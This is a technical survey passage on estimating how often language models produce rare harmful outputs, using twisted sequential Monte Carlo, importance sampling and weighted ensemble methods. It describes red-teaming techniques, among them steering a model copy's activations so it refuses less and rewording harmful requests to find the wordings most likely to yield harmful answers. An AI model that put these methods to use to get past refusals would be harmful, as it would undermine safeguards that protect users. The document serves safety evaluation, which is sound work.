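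The last token needs special treatment because using the true potential there would mean running the harm scorer on 50,000 finished texts per particle. Zhao and colleagues instead draw the last token using a learned approximation, ψ_T, and then multiply the particle's weight by φ/ψ_T. The scorer then runs only once per particle, and errors in the approximation add variance without changing the target.

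### When the harmful token comes last

Suppose that a text is harmful only if its last token is a particular one, and that the base model writes this token with probability 0.001 whatever precedes it. Z is 0.001, as in the "bbb" example. But the ideal twist of every unfinished text is also 0.001, so no opening is more promising than any other and resampling doesn't help. Fifty particles with the base model as the proposal find a harmful text 4.9% of the time, the same as 50 plain draws, compared with 98.5% in the "bbb" example. How much resampling helps therefore depends on whether the probability of a harmful ending builds up over many tokens, which can differ completely between equally rare behaviours.

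The twist-induced proposal can still solve the problem, because with a correct ψ_T it samples the harmful token every time and again gives exactly 0.001 from one draw. But the twist has to identify the right token among 50,000. If the decisive token is known to come last, a tester can find it by running the scorer on every candidate. Otherwise a network has to learn it from texts in which the token appeared, and at a probability of one in a billion there may be no such texts.

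Toxic stories are probably somewhere between these extremes. In the test by Liu and colleagues, copying unfinished texts improved precision about as much as doubling the number of plain draws. That gain would be impossible if every opening were equally likely to turn toxic until the last token. In the "bbb" example, 50 particles matched about 1,550 plain draws, 31 times as many. The stories may contain more early information than the twofold gain suggests, because the activations are an imperfect guide to it.

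### Contrastive twist learning

Summing over all continuations is impossible for a real model, so the twist has to be learned. Zhao and colleagues introduced a method called contrastive twist learning for this. A network with parameters θ supplies the scores ψ_t, and these define a "twisted" distribution over openings of each length:

π_t(x₁ … x_t) = p0(x₁ … x_t) · ψ_t(x₁ … x_t) / Z_t

The training loss is the forward KL from the target's openings to these, added up over all lengths:

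loss = KL(σ(x₁) ‖ π₁(x₁)) + … + KL(σ(x₁ … x_T) ‖ π_T(x₁ … x_T))

They chose forward KL to avoid omissions. If the twist scores an opening too low, resampling drops it early, and the sampler loses every harmful text that begins with it.

Only two parts of each KL depend on θ. One is minus the average of log ψ_t over the target, and the other is log Z_t. The gradient of log Z_t is the average of ∇log ψ_t over π_t, so the direction that reduces the loss at length t is:

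E_σ[∇ log ψ_t] − E_π[∇ log ψ_t]

The σ term raises the scores of openings from harmful texts (positive samples). The π term lowers the scores of openings that the twisted distribution currently produces (negative samples). The two terms cancel when the twisted distribution matches the target. Energy-based models, which learn an unnormalised score for data, are trained with the same kind of difference.

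In the "bbb" example, every harmful text starts with "b". An untrained twist that scores everything 1 leaves the base model unchanged, so "b" makes up 10% of the negative samples and 100% of the positive ones. The gradient therefore pushes the log score of "b" up with strength 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and pushes those of the other tokens down by the same total amount. Once "b" scores 81 times as high as the others, it has a 90% chance under the twisted distribution, and the gradient on its log score has fallen to 0.1.

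Neither kind of sample is easy to get. For negative samples, the normalising constant Z_t is unknown, so the trainer draws openings from a proposal, weights them by p0·ψ_t/q and normalises the weights. There are several ways to get positive samples. In a task that involved filling in missing text, Zhao and colleagues got exact samples without extra computation by letting the base model write 25 tokens and treating the first 15 as an exact sample of text that leads into the last 10. For harm, the trainer can similarly generate a story and then label it harmful with the probability that the classifier assigns. The story is then an exact sample from the target for whichever label came up, but when the harmful behaviour is rare, that label is almost always "harmless".

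Rejection sampling also gives exact positive samples, but it can be too slow. In that case, the trainer runs the sampler with its current, imperfect twist, collects K finished texts and weights them by p0·φ/q. These weights use the harm scorer's score for the finished text, whereas the weights for negative samples use only the twist's scores. The twist therefore gets information about harm only from the positive samples. Each finished text contains an opening of every length, so a single harmful text contributes to training at all T steps.

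### Other ways to learn a twist

Zhao and colleagues compared their method with three others they adapted from earlier work. All of them are meant to approximate the ideal twist, but they fit different quantities and learn from different texts.

| Method | What the network fits | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | The ideal twist, up to a constant at each length | Openings of target samples, compared with openings from the current twisted distribution |
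| Soft Q-learning | The recursion: each score should equal the average score one token later | Texts from any source |
| SIXO | The ideal twist divided by Z | Openings of target samples, compared with openings from the base model |
| FUDGE | The ideal twist itself | Openings from any source, finished by the base model |

Soft Q-learning, a method from reinforcement learning, penalises the squared difference between log ψ_t and the logarithm of the average ψ_{t+1} over next tokens. At the last token, it fits log ψ_T to log φ. It needs no target samples, but information about harm enters training only at the final token and has to propagate back through the text, along with any errors. If the potential is yes-or-no, harmless texts need a small positive value in place of zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. When the behaviour is rare, nearly every training text would receive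 this same value.

SIXO (Lawson et al., 2022) learns tw‌ists by training a network to classify whether an opening came from the target or the base model. If both sources supply equally many openings, the correct odds in favor of the target are σ(x₁ … x_t)/p0(x₁ … x_t), which equals ψ*_t/Z by the earlier formula. The negative samples are exact because they come straight from the base model, but the positive samples are as hard to find as in contrastive twist learning.

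FUDGE, which Kevin Yang and Dan Klein introduced in 2021, trains a classifier to predict from an opening whether the finished text will have the property. Its predictions are correct on average only if the base model writes the endings of the training texts, or the trainer corrects for the difference. Uncorrected endings from a sampler that favours harm would make the classifier overestimate the probability of harm. The openings can come from anywhere, so a trainer can choose ones that seem likely to lead to harm. If the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 draws, random openings would yield only about one positive label per 100,000 finished texts.

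Of the four methods, contrastive twist learning matched the target most closely on toxic stories. SIXO did slightly better at filling in missing text, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to its exact negative samples. The ranking therefore depends on which samples are available, and exact positive samples are scarce when the harm is rare.

### The twist as a value function

Reinforcement learning researchers had long been estimating a similar quantity, called the value function. They describe a task as a series of states and actions that ends in a reward, and the value of a state is the expected reward from there on. In text generation, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward can be the potential of the finished text. If the base model chooses all the remaining tokens, the value is exactly the ideal twist. Learning this value is called policy evaluation,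 which means predicting how a fixed way of acting will turn out. Mudgal and colleagues took this view in their 2023 work on controlled decoding and called such functions "prefix scorers".

With an exponentiated score, φ = exp(β·h), the match extends to a common form of reinforcement learning in which the system earns reward but pays a penalty for departing from the base model. Defining V_t as (1/β)·log ψ*_t turns the recursion into:

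V_t(x₁ … x_t) = (1/β) · log Σ p0(v | x₁ … x_t) · exp(β · V_{t+1}(x₁ … x_t, v))

This is the "soft" version of the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. For the empty text, V₀ is (1/β)·log Z, the maximum given earlier. Many reinforcement learning systems train a critic, which predicts values, and an actor, which chooses actions. The twist corresponds to the critic, and the twist-induced proposal corresponds to the actor.

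The aims differ, though. A system that seeks the highest reward can take the best action at every step, but Zhao and colleagues warn that doing this does not sample from the target, even with a perfect twist. In the example with four completions and a threshold potential, always taking the completion with the largest p0·φ would return only crude abuse, never the elaborate kind.

### Learning from examples that are missing

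The ideal twist of the empty text is Z, the probability of the rare event. Computing the ideal twist therefore includes solving the original estimation problem, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. One can instead learn the twist from examples, but ordinary sampling produces only one positive example per 1/Z texts on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that learning the twist is itself a hard rare-event problem, and they note that contrastive twist learning needs positive samples for a yes-or-no event.

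Suppose harm occurs once in 100,000 texts and each training step uses 1,000 texts from a sampler whose twist is still untrained. With a yes-or-no potential, a harmful text turns up about once in 100 steps. In the other steps, every positive weight is zero and the twist learns nothing about harm. When a harmful text does turn up, it gets the entire weight for that step, so the network learns to favour the openings of this one text. The sampler may then produce more texts like it, which train the network further in the same direction, while other kinds of harm remain undiscovered.

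This circular problem can be overcome if the first few successes come soon enough, because each success makes the next more likely. Zhao and colleagues trained useful twists for their thresholded toxic stories without exact positive samples, even though such stories are rare. But Xun and colleagues found that, with only yes-or-no labels, training methods of this kind often failed on the rarest behaviours because there were too few hits to learn from.

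Yang and colleagues do without harmful examples by training a copy of the model on a differentiable substitute for the event. The substitute provides a gradient even when no sample shows the behaviour, but someone has to design a suitable one for each behaviour. Two other approaches keep the twist and try to make harmful texts less rare during its training.

### Retraining the model that the twist builds on

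Kim and colleagues start from the idea that a twist is easier to learn if the underlying model already produces the unwanted text fairly often. To get such a model, they fine-tune a copy of the base model on the sampler's output, a method they call self-distillation.

1. Learn a twist for the base model by contrastive twist learning.
2. Generate texts with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, using that model and twist.
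3. Fine-tune the model on these texts, which gives a new model, p₁.
4. Learn a new twist for p₁, using a corrected potential.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new model and twist.

The correction in step 4 keeps the target the same. The new potential is φ₁(x) = p0(x)·φ(x)/p₁(x), so p₁·φ₁ is still p0·φ. Without the correction, each round would apply the potential again. If p₁ had learned the target perfectly, multiplying it by φ would give p0·φ². The sampler would then drift towards text that is more toxic but less typical of the base model.

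They tested the method on the same 33-million-parameter story model that Zhao and colleagues used, with a single prompt, "Once upon a time, there was a". The potential was the classifier's toxicity probability raised to the tenth power. Rejection sampling with this potential accepted 0.06% of the base model's stories, or about one in 1,700, and the accepted stories had an average toxicity of 0.913. With the plain classifier probability as the potential, it accepted 0.99% of the stories, and these had an average toxicity of 0.378. They chose the stronger potential to simulate a sparse signal, but one in 1,700 is still far more common than the behaviours that safety testers worry about most.

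After two rounds, the samples' average toxicity was closer to that of the true target, and the sampler needed fewer particles to get there. It also gave a better combination of toxicity and variety than two standard fine-tuning methods, DPO and GRPO. Kim and colleagues measured variety by how similar the stories' sentence embeddings were, which shows whether a sampler repeats itself but not whether it produces each kind of toxic story as often as the target does.

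Forward KL is a better test of that, and it improved much less. For the twist-induced proposal, it fell from 7.971 to 7.030 in the first round and to 7.016 in the second. The rejection-sampling results give an upper bound on the forward KL of the unmodified base model, which equals the average of log φ over target stories minus log Z. Z is the acceptance rate, so minus log Z is about 7.4. The average of log φ is ten times the average log toxicity, which makes it at most 10·log 0.913, or −0.9. The base model's forward KL is therefore at most about 6.6, even allowing for rounding in the acceptance rate.

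By this measure, the trained proposal covered the target worse than the base model did. It was much better at producing toxic stories, but the geometric average of the probabilities it gave the target's stories was lower than the base model's. It probably concentrated on some kinds of toxic story and neglected others. Resampling and importance weights can correct the proportions among the stories the proposal produces, but a batch of 50 particles will rarely contain the neglected kinds. Self-distillation may make this worse, because each new model learns only from what the previous sampler produced. Self-distillation still depends on the first twist, which has to learn from the original model and its rare successes.

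### Training through rarer and rarer events

The other approach begins with milder text. Zixuan Liu, Fangzheng Wu and two colleagues proposed it in August 2026 in *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*. The same four wrote the weighted ensemble paper with Gustavo Didier two months later. According to Xun and colleagues, the method uses a classifier's score as a curriculum, applying contrastive twist learning to samples with progressively higher scores.

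The reasoning is the same as in multilevel splitting. If γ₁ < γ₂ < … < γ_L are rising thresholds on the harm score h, and the last one defines harm, then:

Z = P(h ≥ γ₁) · P(h ≥ γ₂ | h ≥ γ₁) · … · P(h ≥ γ_L | h ≥ γ_{L−1})

Suppose each threshold is set so that a tenth of the texts that passed the previous one also pass the next. Reaching a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 draws then takes five levels. At the first level, 1,000 draws from the base model contain about 100 texts above the lowest threshold, enough to train a first twist. A sampler with that twist draws another 1,000 texts, mostly above that threshold, and about 100 of them also pass the second. If every twist worked perfectly, 5,000 draws would provide about 100 positive samples at every level, including the last. Plain sampling would need about ten million draws to produce 100 examples of the behaviour. Real twists are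 imperfect, and training them takes computation, so the actual saving would be smaller.

Choosing the thresholds from the current samples' scores avoids having to guess them in advance. Parulekar and Liu use such adaptive thresholds to estimate how often random prompts make a particular token the model's most likely choice. They search among the model's internal activations and do not learn a twist.

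The method depends on the intermediate texts leading towards the harmful ones. If most severe abuse grows out of text that is already mildly insulting, a twist trained on mild insults gives the sampler a useful start. But some severe texts may open differently from the mild ones. A polite story that turns vicious in its last sentence could share almost nothing with the insults that dominate the lower levels, so the early twists would steer the sampler away from it. The sampler would then find plenty of harmful text of one kind but underestimate Z in most runs.

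It also needs a graded scorer. Yang and colleagues argue that a score can guide a search only if it varies informatively among unfinished texts and among finished texts in which the event did not happen. A toxicity classifier may do this reasonably well, but their example of an agent that deletes important data through a combination of tool calls has no natural levels. Someone would have to decide which harmless sequences of tool calls count as near misses, and the sampler would then search for deletions that resemble them. Xun and colleagues left adaptive multilevel twisted SMC out of their yes-or-no benchmark for this reason.

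## Measuring how faithful the samples are, and the first experiments

A sampler can have a hit rate of 100% and still find only one kind of harmful text. In the extreme case, it prints the same harmful story every time, so a developer who reads a thousand outputs learns no more than from reading the first.

The reverse KL of such a sampler is minus the logarithm of the story's share of the target. It is 0.69 if the story makes up half of the target and 13.8 if it makes up a millionth. Reverse KL is therefore large when the target is varied but small when the repeated story dominates it. Forward KL is infinite in both cases.

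Forward KL can stay low despite the opposite fault. Suppose a sampler draws from the target 90% of the time and otherwise writes harmful gibberish that is 10²⁰ times as likely under the sampler as under the target. Its forward KL is only 0.11, but its reverse KL is 4.5, so a tester has to compute both directions to catch both faults.

### Bounding log Z from both sides

Both KL formulas contain log Z, which is unknown. Zhao and colleagues showed in 2024 how to bound it from below and above. The idea is easiest to see with a single draw and its importance weight, w(x) = p0(x)·φ(x)/q(x). Rearranging the two KL formulas gives:

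E_q[log w(x)] = log Z − KL(q‖σ)

E_σ[log w(x)] = log Z + KL(σ‖q)

KL divergence is never negative, so averaging the log weight over the sampler's own draws gives at most log Z, and averaging it over draws from the target gives at least log Z. The difference between the two averages is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, called the symmetrised KL.

In the four-completion example, the proposal that produces crude and elaborate abuse equally often has an average log weight of −9.72 over its own draws and −8.84 over target draws. These averages give a lower bound of 0.000060 and an upper bound of 0.000144 on Z, whose true value is 0.0001. The two averages differ by 0.88, which is the sum of the reverse KL (0.51) and the forward KL (0.37).

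Using more draws brings the bounds closer together. For the lower bound, the tester runs sequential Monte Carlo as usual and takes the logarithm of the resulting estimate, Ẑ. The average of Ẑ is Z and the logarithm is concave, so the average of log Ẑ is at most log Z.

The upper bound comes from a modified run that carries one exact sample from the target:

1. Draw a finished text from the target and assign it to a random one of the K particles.
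2. At each step, extend the other K − 1 particles with the proposal, and extend the planted particle with its own next token.
3. Weight all K particles as usual and record the average weight.
4. When resampling, keep one copy of the planted opening in a random position. Fill the other K − 1 places by ordinary resampling, which may copy the planted opening again.
5. Multiply the recorded averages to get Ẑ.

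Planting a target sample tends to raise the estimate, and without resampling a short calculation shows by how much. An ordinary run produces a given set of K texts with probability q(x₁)·…·q(x_K). In a planted run, one text comes from σ instead of q, and each position is equally likely to hold it. The probability of the same set is therefore the ordinary probability times the average of σ(x_i)/q(x_i). Each of these ratios equals w(x_i)/Z, so:

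probability in a planted run = probability in an ordinary run · Ẑ/Z

Zhao and colleagues prove the same identity for runs with resampling, where the record of a run includes every token and every copying decision. Taking logarithms and averaging gives:

E_ordinary[log Ẑ] = log Z − KL(ordinary‖planted)

E_planted[log Ẑ] = log Z + KL(planted‖ordinary)

These divergences compare whole runs, but the tester wants to know about the one text that a run returns. If the tester picks that text with probability proportional to its final weight, an ordinary run returns an approximate target sample and a planted run returns an exact one. By the data processing inequality, discarding the rest of the record cannot make the two kinds of run easier to tell apart, so the symmetrised KL between the returned text's distribution and the target is at most the gap between the bounds. With two draws from the half-and-half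 proposal, for example, the gap is 0.44. The returned text is crude abuse 70% of the time instead of the correct 90%, which gives a symmetrised KL of 0.27.

The bounds hold for averages over many runs, and a tester with few exact samples may estimate the upper bound badly. For example, suppose elaborate abuse makes up a tenth of the target, but the proposal writes it only once in a million draws. On average, nine in ten planted runs have crude abuse planted in them and look like ordinary runs, with log Ẑ near −9.3. In the tenth, the planted text is elaborate and has a weight of 10, so with 50 particles log Ẑ jumps to about −1.6. This jump reveals a fault in the proposal that can't be seen from the ordinary weights. But there is a 12% chance that none of twenty planted runs would include elaborate abuse, and for a kind of harm that makes up only 1% of the target, the chance of missing it is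 82%.

### When an exact sample is available

Rejection sampling gives exact samples whenever the potential has a known maximum, as thresholds and classifier probabilities do. A classifier probability raised to the tenth power also never exceeds 1. Zhao and colleagues treat this potential as a case without exact samples, but Kim and colleagues later sampled from such a target by rejection.

Even with a known maximum, one exact sample of a one-in-a-billion behaviour takes about a billion draws. A tester who cannot make that many draws cannot compute the upper bound or the forward KL. Harmful text from another source, such as the same model instructed to swear, cannot replace the exact sample, because the inequality holds only if the planted text comes from σ. The tester can still compute the reverse KL up to the unknown log Z, which is enough to rank samplers but not to tell whether the best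 one is close to the target.

The lower bound also remains, and it rises as the tester adds particles. If it levels off, the sampler may have converged on Z, or it may have found all the kinds of harm it can and missed others. Because the estimate Ẑ from a single run is never negative and averages to Z, it exceeds 20·Z at most 5% of the time, so Ẑ/20 is a lower limit on Z with 95% confidence. A tester can use this limit to show that harm is at least that common, but a safety case usually needs evidence that harm is rare.

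If rejection sampling supplies exact samples, it also estimates Z directly, with a relative error of about 22% from twenty accepted samples. The two-sided bounds are then most useful for checking a fast sampler before relying on it for thousands of further samples.

### How many draws a sampler needs

A sampler that differs from the target can still give a reliable estimate of Z if the tester weights its draws and takes enough of them. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that about e^KL(σ‖q) draws are necessary and sufficient, provided that log[σ(x)/q(x)] does not vary too much among texts from the target. With a yes-or-no potential, this divergence splits into two parts, a step that Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) use in a proof in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*:

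KL(σ‖q) = KL(σ‖q_hits) − log(hit rate)

Here q_hits is the distribution of the sampler's harmful outputs alone. The number of draws is therefore about:

e^KL(σ‖q_hits) / (hit rate)

A sampler with a 90% hit rate and a forward KL of 8 among its hits needs about 3,300 draws, while one with a 20% hit rate and a forward KL of 2 needs about 37.

With too few draws, the estimate of Z is usually too low. Xun and colleagues gave each of several thousand samplers 960 draws. For the 1,394 samplers that needed fewer than 960 by this rule, the median estimate was about 7% too low. Most of the others underestimated Z, and the shortfall grew with the number of draws they needed.

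The condition on variation matters in practice. Suppose every output of a sampler is a hit, but nearly all its draws come from one half of the target and only one in a million comes from the other half. Its forward KL is 6.2, which suggests that about 500 draws (e^6.2) are enough. A batch of 500 would almost certainly contain only the first half and put Z at half its true value. The exact condition, given by Beh and colleagues, is that the number of draws must be large compared with σ(x)/q(x) for nearly every text from the target. For the rarely sampled half, that ratio is 500,000. The problem would again not be visible in the observed weights, and Chatterjee and Diaconis caution against judging convergence by their variance.

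### Finding very toxic stories

Zhao and colleagues first used the bounds to test whether learned twists help find very rare text. Their base model was TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on stories that use words three- to four-year-olds typically understand, according to Liu and colleagues. The model continued the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a" for ten tokens. The potential was the yes-or-no threshold at 99% predicted toxicity. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of draws to find one text that passes, so log Z is roughly −12 to −14.

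The twist was a small network on top of the frozen base model. Contrastive twist learning trained it for 5,000 updates with batches of 1,000 texts and no exact positive samples. Training therefore used about five million texts. Rejection sampling would have collected between 5 and 50 exact samples from that many texts, so the learned sampler saves computation only when someone wants many samples for the same prompt and behaviour.

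They then compared the base model and the twist-induced proposal, each with and without resampling. They ran each setting 20 times, planting a different exact sample each time for the upper bound. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, they added 10⁻¹⁶ to the potential, so a run that found nothing had a log estimate of about −36.

With the base model as the proposal and no resampling, most runs found nothing and the lower bound stayed near that floor. Adding resampling with the learned twists copied promising openings, while the base model still chose every token. This brought the two bounds together, but only with many particles. The twist-induced proposal brought them equally close with orders of magnitude fewer particles.

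Once the twist was in the proposal, resampling made no visible difference. Importance sampling with the learned proposal did as well as full sequential Monte Carlo, so the improvement came from the proposal. This fits the theory, since a good twist makes the incremental weights nearly equal and leaves resampling little to correct. Resampling may matter more for longer texts or poorer twists, but on this task it was worth the extra computation only when the base model proposed the tokens.

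A close match to the target also doesn't show that the classifier is right. Zhao and colleagues printed one longer story to illustrate a target that uses the tenth power of the classifier probability. In the story, a girl named Lily gets her thumb stuck in her shoe and goes to hospital. The classifier gave it a probability of about 88% of being toxic. They suggest this was because of words such as "suck", "hurt" and "cry".

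### Comparing learned samplers

The second toxicity experiment measured how closely single draws from different samplers matched the target. Zhao and colleagues generated 20 tokens and used the classifier probability itself as the potential. This target is much less rare than the first experiment's, and rejection-sampling figures from Kim and colleagues suggest that the results concern mildly toxic text more than the extreme text of that experiment.

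The experiments compared the four ways of learning a twist with two methods that train a proposal directly. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, minimises reverse KL here. DPG (distributional policy gradient) minimises forward KL by training on samples with importance weights. For a fair comparison, PPO and DPG learned an adjustment to the base model's token probabilities, as the twist methods do.

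Zhao and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds. To compute the divergences, they estimated log Z from the two-sided bounds and used the same estimate for every method, so any error in it would shift all the results equally. They also collected 2,000 exact samples by rejection sampling, which took several hours. The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals across seeds.

| Method | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
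|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 ± 0.05 | 1.07 ± 0.02 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 ± 0.09 | 1.42 ± 0.03 |
| SIXO | 1.71 ± 0.06 | 1.98 ± 0.04 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 ± 0.26 | 2.00 ± 0.13 |
| DPG | 1.09 ± 0.05 | 1.12 ± 0.03 |
| PPO | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 1.32 ± 0.04 |

PPO had the lowest reverse KL and contrastive twist learning the lowest forward KL, as their training objectives suggest. PPO's higher forward KL means it gave less probability to some of the text in the target. But the practical difference is small. By the sample-size rule, contrastive twist learning needs about three draws, PPO about four and FUDGE about seven. DPG is practically tied with contrastive twist learning, because estimating each average from 2,000 samples adds an uncertainty of 0.05 to 0.10.

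DPG's output cannot serve directly as a twist for resampling. Multiplying its scores for all possible next tokens by the same factor leaves the token probabilities unchanged, so training does not determine that factor, and it can differ between openings. Resampling compares openings, so these arbitrary factors distort the comparison. Zhao and colleagues found that resampling with such scores could give worse bounds than not resampling. Contrastive twist learning avoids this problem by fitting the distribution of whole openings at each length.

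### Training on exact samples

All the toxicity results above come from training on approximate positive samples, since exact ones usually take too much compute to draw. To measure how much the approximation hurts performance, Zhao and colleagues also trained four of the methods on exact samples from rejection sampling and compared them with the same methods trained on an equal number of approximate samples.

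| Method | Reverse KL, exact | Forward KL, exact | Reverse KL, approximate | Forward KL, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 2.54 | 2.68 | 2.99 | 3.22 |
| Soft Q-learning | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.48 | 3.49 |
| SIXO | 2.37 | 2.52 | 2.70 | 3.05 |
| DPG | 1.51 | 1.50 | 2.35 | 2.48 |

All values are higher than in the main comparison because rejection sampling was slow and left time for fewer updates. Exact samples helped every method, especially DPG. Its forward KL fell from 2.48 to 1.50, which by the sample-size rule reduces the number of draws needed from about 12 to between 4 and 5.

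Zhao and colleagues conclude that DPG may be preferable when exact samples are available and contrastive twist learning when they are not. The toxicity results support only the first conclusion. With approximate samples, DPG was well ahead at this early stage of training and about level with contrastive twist learning by the end of the longer runs.

In a test on product reviews, GPT-2 Medium (an older general-purpose language model) continued "I bought this" for ten tokens, and the potential was a classifier's probability that the text was a one-star review. With approximate samples, contrastive twist learning had the lowest divergences, 0.55 reverse and 0.47 forward, compared with 0.72 and 0.57 for DPG. It did no better in a separate run with exact samples.

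The third task was filling in missing text, where exact samples required no extra computation. DPG had the lowest forward KL at 4.90, followed by SIXO at 7.43, contrastive twist learning at 8.87 and PPO at 14.07. PPO had a lower reverse KL than contrastive twist learning, 19.37 against 23.93, so the two directions again ranked the methods differently. In the example Zhao and colleagues give, DPG's text fits the given continuation grammatically, while the texts from SIXO and contrastive twist learning do not.

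These experiments used small models and at most 20 generated tokens, apart from the illustrative story. Liu and colleagues later reused the toxic stories as the small-scale part of a study that also covers larger models. Zhao and colleagues did not test prompting or attacks that search for prompts, so their results don't show whether asking the model for a toxic story would have found similar text with much less compute.

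## Estimating how often a model produces a harmful output

A developer may want examples of harmful outputs to read and train against, or an estimate of how often the model produces them. An exact sampler of the target distribution would serve both purposes. Real samplers are imperfect, and their errors can make the estimate inaccurate even when the examples are still useful.

Suppose one in 100,000 answers is harmful. A sampler that produces only harmful text but covers only half of the target supplies plenty of examples, but its estimate of Z converges to half the true value. A second sampler produces harmful text only 1% of the time, but in exactly the right proportions. In 10,000 draws it produces about 100 harmful outputs, and because these all have the same weight, they are enough to estimate Z to within about 10%. Plain sampling needs ten million draws for the same accuracy. However,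 collecting 10,000 harmful examples from the second sampler takes about a million draws.

Some methods can find harmful outputs or estimate their probability, but not both. A tester who gets harmful answers through a chat window, without token probabilities, has examples but can't compute the weights needed for an estimate. Parulekar and Liu's method gives a probability but no example outputs, because it searches among possible internal activations, which need not correspond to any text.

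### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling with an altered copy of the model as the proposal. They change the copy's internal activations so that it refuses harmful requests less often. Strengthening this change produces more harmful answers, but those answers are less likely under the base model, so the importance weights vary more.

Researchers can limit how much the importance weights vary by letting the altered copy write only the opening and the base model write the rest. Each later token then multiplies the weight by exactly 1, which avoids the extreme weights that make importance sampling unreliable on long texts. This probably works well for refusals, because a model usually refuses in its first words. Researchers can also blend the two models' token probabilities. If the base model makes up a tenth of the blend, no token can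 multiply the weight by more than ten, and the blend can still produce any text that the base model can.

To choose the settings, they draw answers at random settings, weight the harmful ones to approximate the target distribution, and pick the settings that make those weighted answers most probable on average. This minimises an estimate of the forward KL. They do this once per model, on a tenth of the requests, and use the same settings for every request. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, trained their toxic-story twist for a single prompt.

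Angell and colleagues ran their main test on the same five models as their repeated-sampling experiment, with the same 313 harmful requests from the jailbreak benchmark StrongREJECT. With 1,000 draws from the proposal per request, most estimates agreed with reference figures from 10,000 plain draws. They estimate that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and report that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. These figures are for the number of answers drawn, not the amount of computation, and both models have to process every answer to compute its weight.

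Another experiment used harmless but leading questions, 20 to test for flattering agreement with the user and 20 to test for invented facts. One question was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, importance sampling did at least as well as plain sampling at every sample size. Its lead was larger for flattering agreement, which was the rarer fault.

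### How far the reference can confirm the estimates

When the probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 reference draws contain one harmful answer on average, so the reference estimate has a relative error of about 100%. Even ten harmful answers give a 95% interval for the probability of 0.00048 to 0.0018. For outputs this rare, agreement with the reference estimate can therefore confirm little more than the order of magnitude.

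The comparison also leaves out every request that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 draws, about 73% of requests for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. This biases the reference upward for the requests that remain. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 draws. If it does, its reference value is at least 1 in 10,000, so an accurate estimate looks at least ten times too low.

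Some of the estimates are too small to check by plain sampling. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and zero for Qwen2.5-7B. The estimates could be this low because the base model almost never complies with that wording of the request, or because the altered copy complies in words the base model would rarely use and misses the wordings the base model would use.

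High estimates are easier to verify. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times and estimated the probability of harm for every version. For each of 100 requests, they then took the version with the highest estimate and drew 100 answers by ordinary sampling. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. These results show that the estimator is good at picking out risky wordings, but the test doesn't measure its accuracy at 10⁻¹².

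All the tests used single-turn requests and models that answer without reasoning first. With a reasoning model, the weight has to include every reasoning token, even if the judge reads only the answer. In a conversation, the weight is the product of the weights for each of the model's turns. Angell and colleagues give formulas for both cases but did not test them. The longer texts would make it more likely that a single weight dominates the estimate.

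### Weighted ensemble sampling

Liu and colleagues leave the base model unaltered and change only how they share out the effort. Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim devised the method in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other. For text it works like this:

1. Start N empty texts after the prompt, each with weight 1/N.
2. Extend every text by a few tokens from the base model. The weights stay the same.
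3. Sort the texts into groups that seem to differ in their chances of ending in harm.
4. Give each occupied group about the same number of places. Fill a group's places by drawing from its texts, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights. Divide the group's total weight equally among its new members.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the texts are complete. The total weight of the harmful ones is the estimate of Z.

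Suppose that 990 of 1,000 texts are bland and 10 are promising, and that each promising text has a 10% chance of ending in harm while the bland ones have none. Z is then 0.001, and plain sampling would find one harmful text on average, with a relative error of about 100%. Weighted ensemble sampling resamples each group to 500 texts, so each bland text now has a weight of 0.00198 and each promising one 0.00002. About 50 of the promising texts end in harm, and their total weight is 0.001. The relative error falls to about 34%, mostly because the number of promising texts among the original 1,000 varies by chance and could have been 7 or 13 instead of 10. Plain sampling would need about 8,500 texts to reach the same error.

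The estimate is unbiased however the texts are grouped, because the base model writes every token and each group keeps its total weight. But a poor grouping can be worse than not grouping at all. If a bland text did become harmful, it would count 99 times as much as a promising one and add almost 0.002 to an estimate that should be 0.001.

Liu and colleagues work out how much each group adds to the variance at a checkpoint. For large N, the contribution is:

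π² · H / (α · N)

Here π is the probability that the base model's text falls in the group, and α is the group's share of the places. H is the variance of the ideal twist at the next checkpoint among texts that pass through the group. A good grouping puts texts with similar prospects together, which makes H small. The best share of places is proportional to π·√H, but a tester cannot compute this without knowing the ideal twist, so Liu and colleagues use equal shares.

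When the texts are divided equally among the groups, adding groups leaves fewer texts in each. Doubling the number of groups therefore helps only if it more than halves the sum of π²·H. In a test on one toxic-story prompt, the average estimate was off by 36% with 4 groups, 10% with 12 groups and 91% with 16. Resampling every two tokens instead of every four also did worse, with an error of 67%.

### When a small spread is misleading

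A tester would normally judge such a method by how much its estimates vary from run to run, and Liu and colleagues calculate its gain over plain sampling from that spread. The calculated gain can be high even when the estimates are far too low on average. On the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a", they tested a variant that grouped texts only by the harm score of the unfinished text. The average of 40 runs was 12% of the reference value, yet the calculated gain was 23.6 times, by far the highest of the five variants compared.

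Since the method is unbiased, the missing 88% must come from rare runs with very high estimates, and none of the 40 runs was one of these. Without them, both the average and the spread were too small, and the error showed only in the comparison with the independent reference.

### Tests against twisted sequential Monte Carlo

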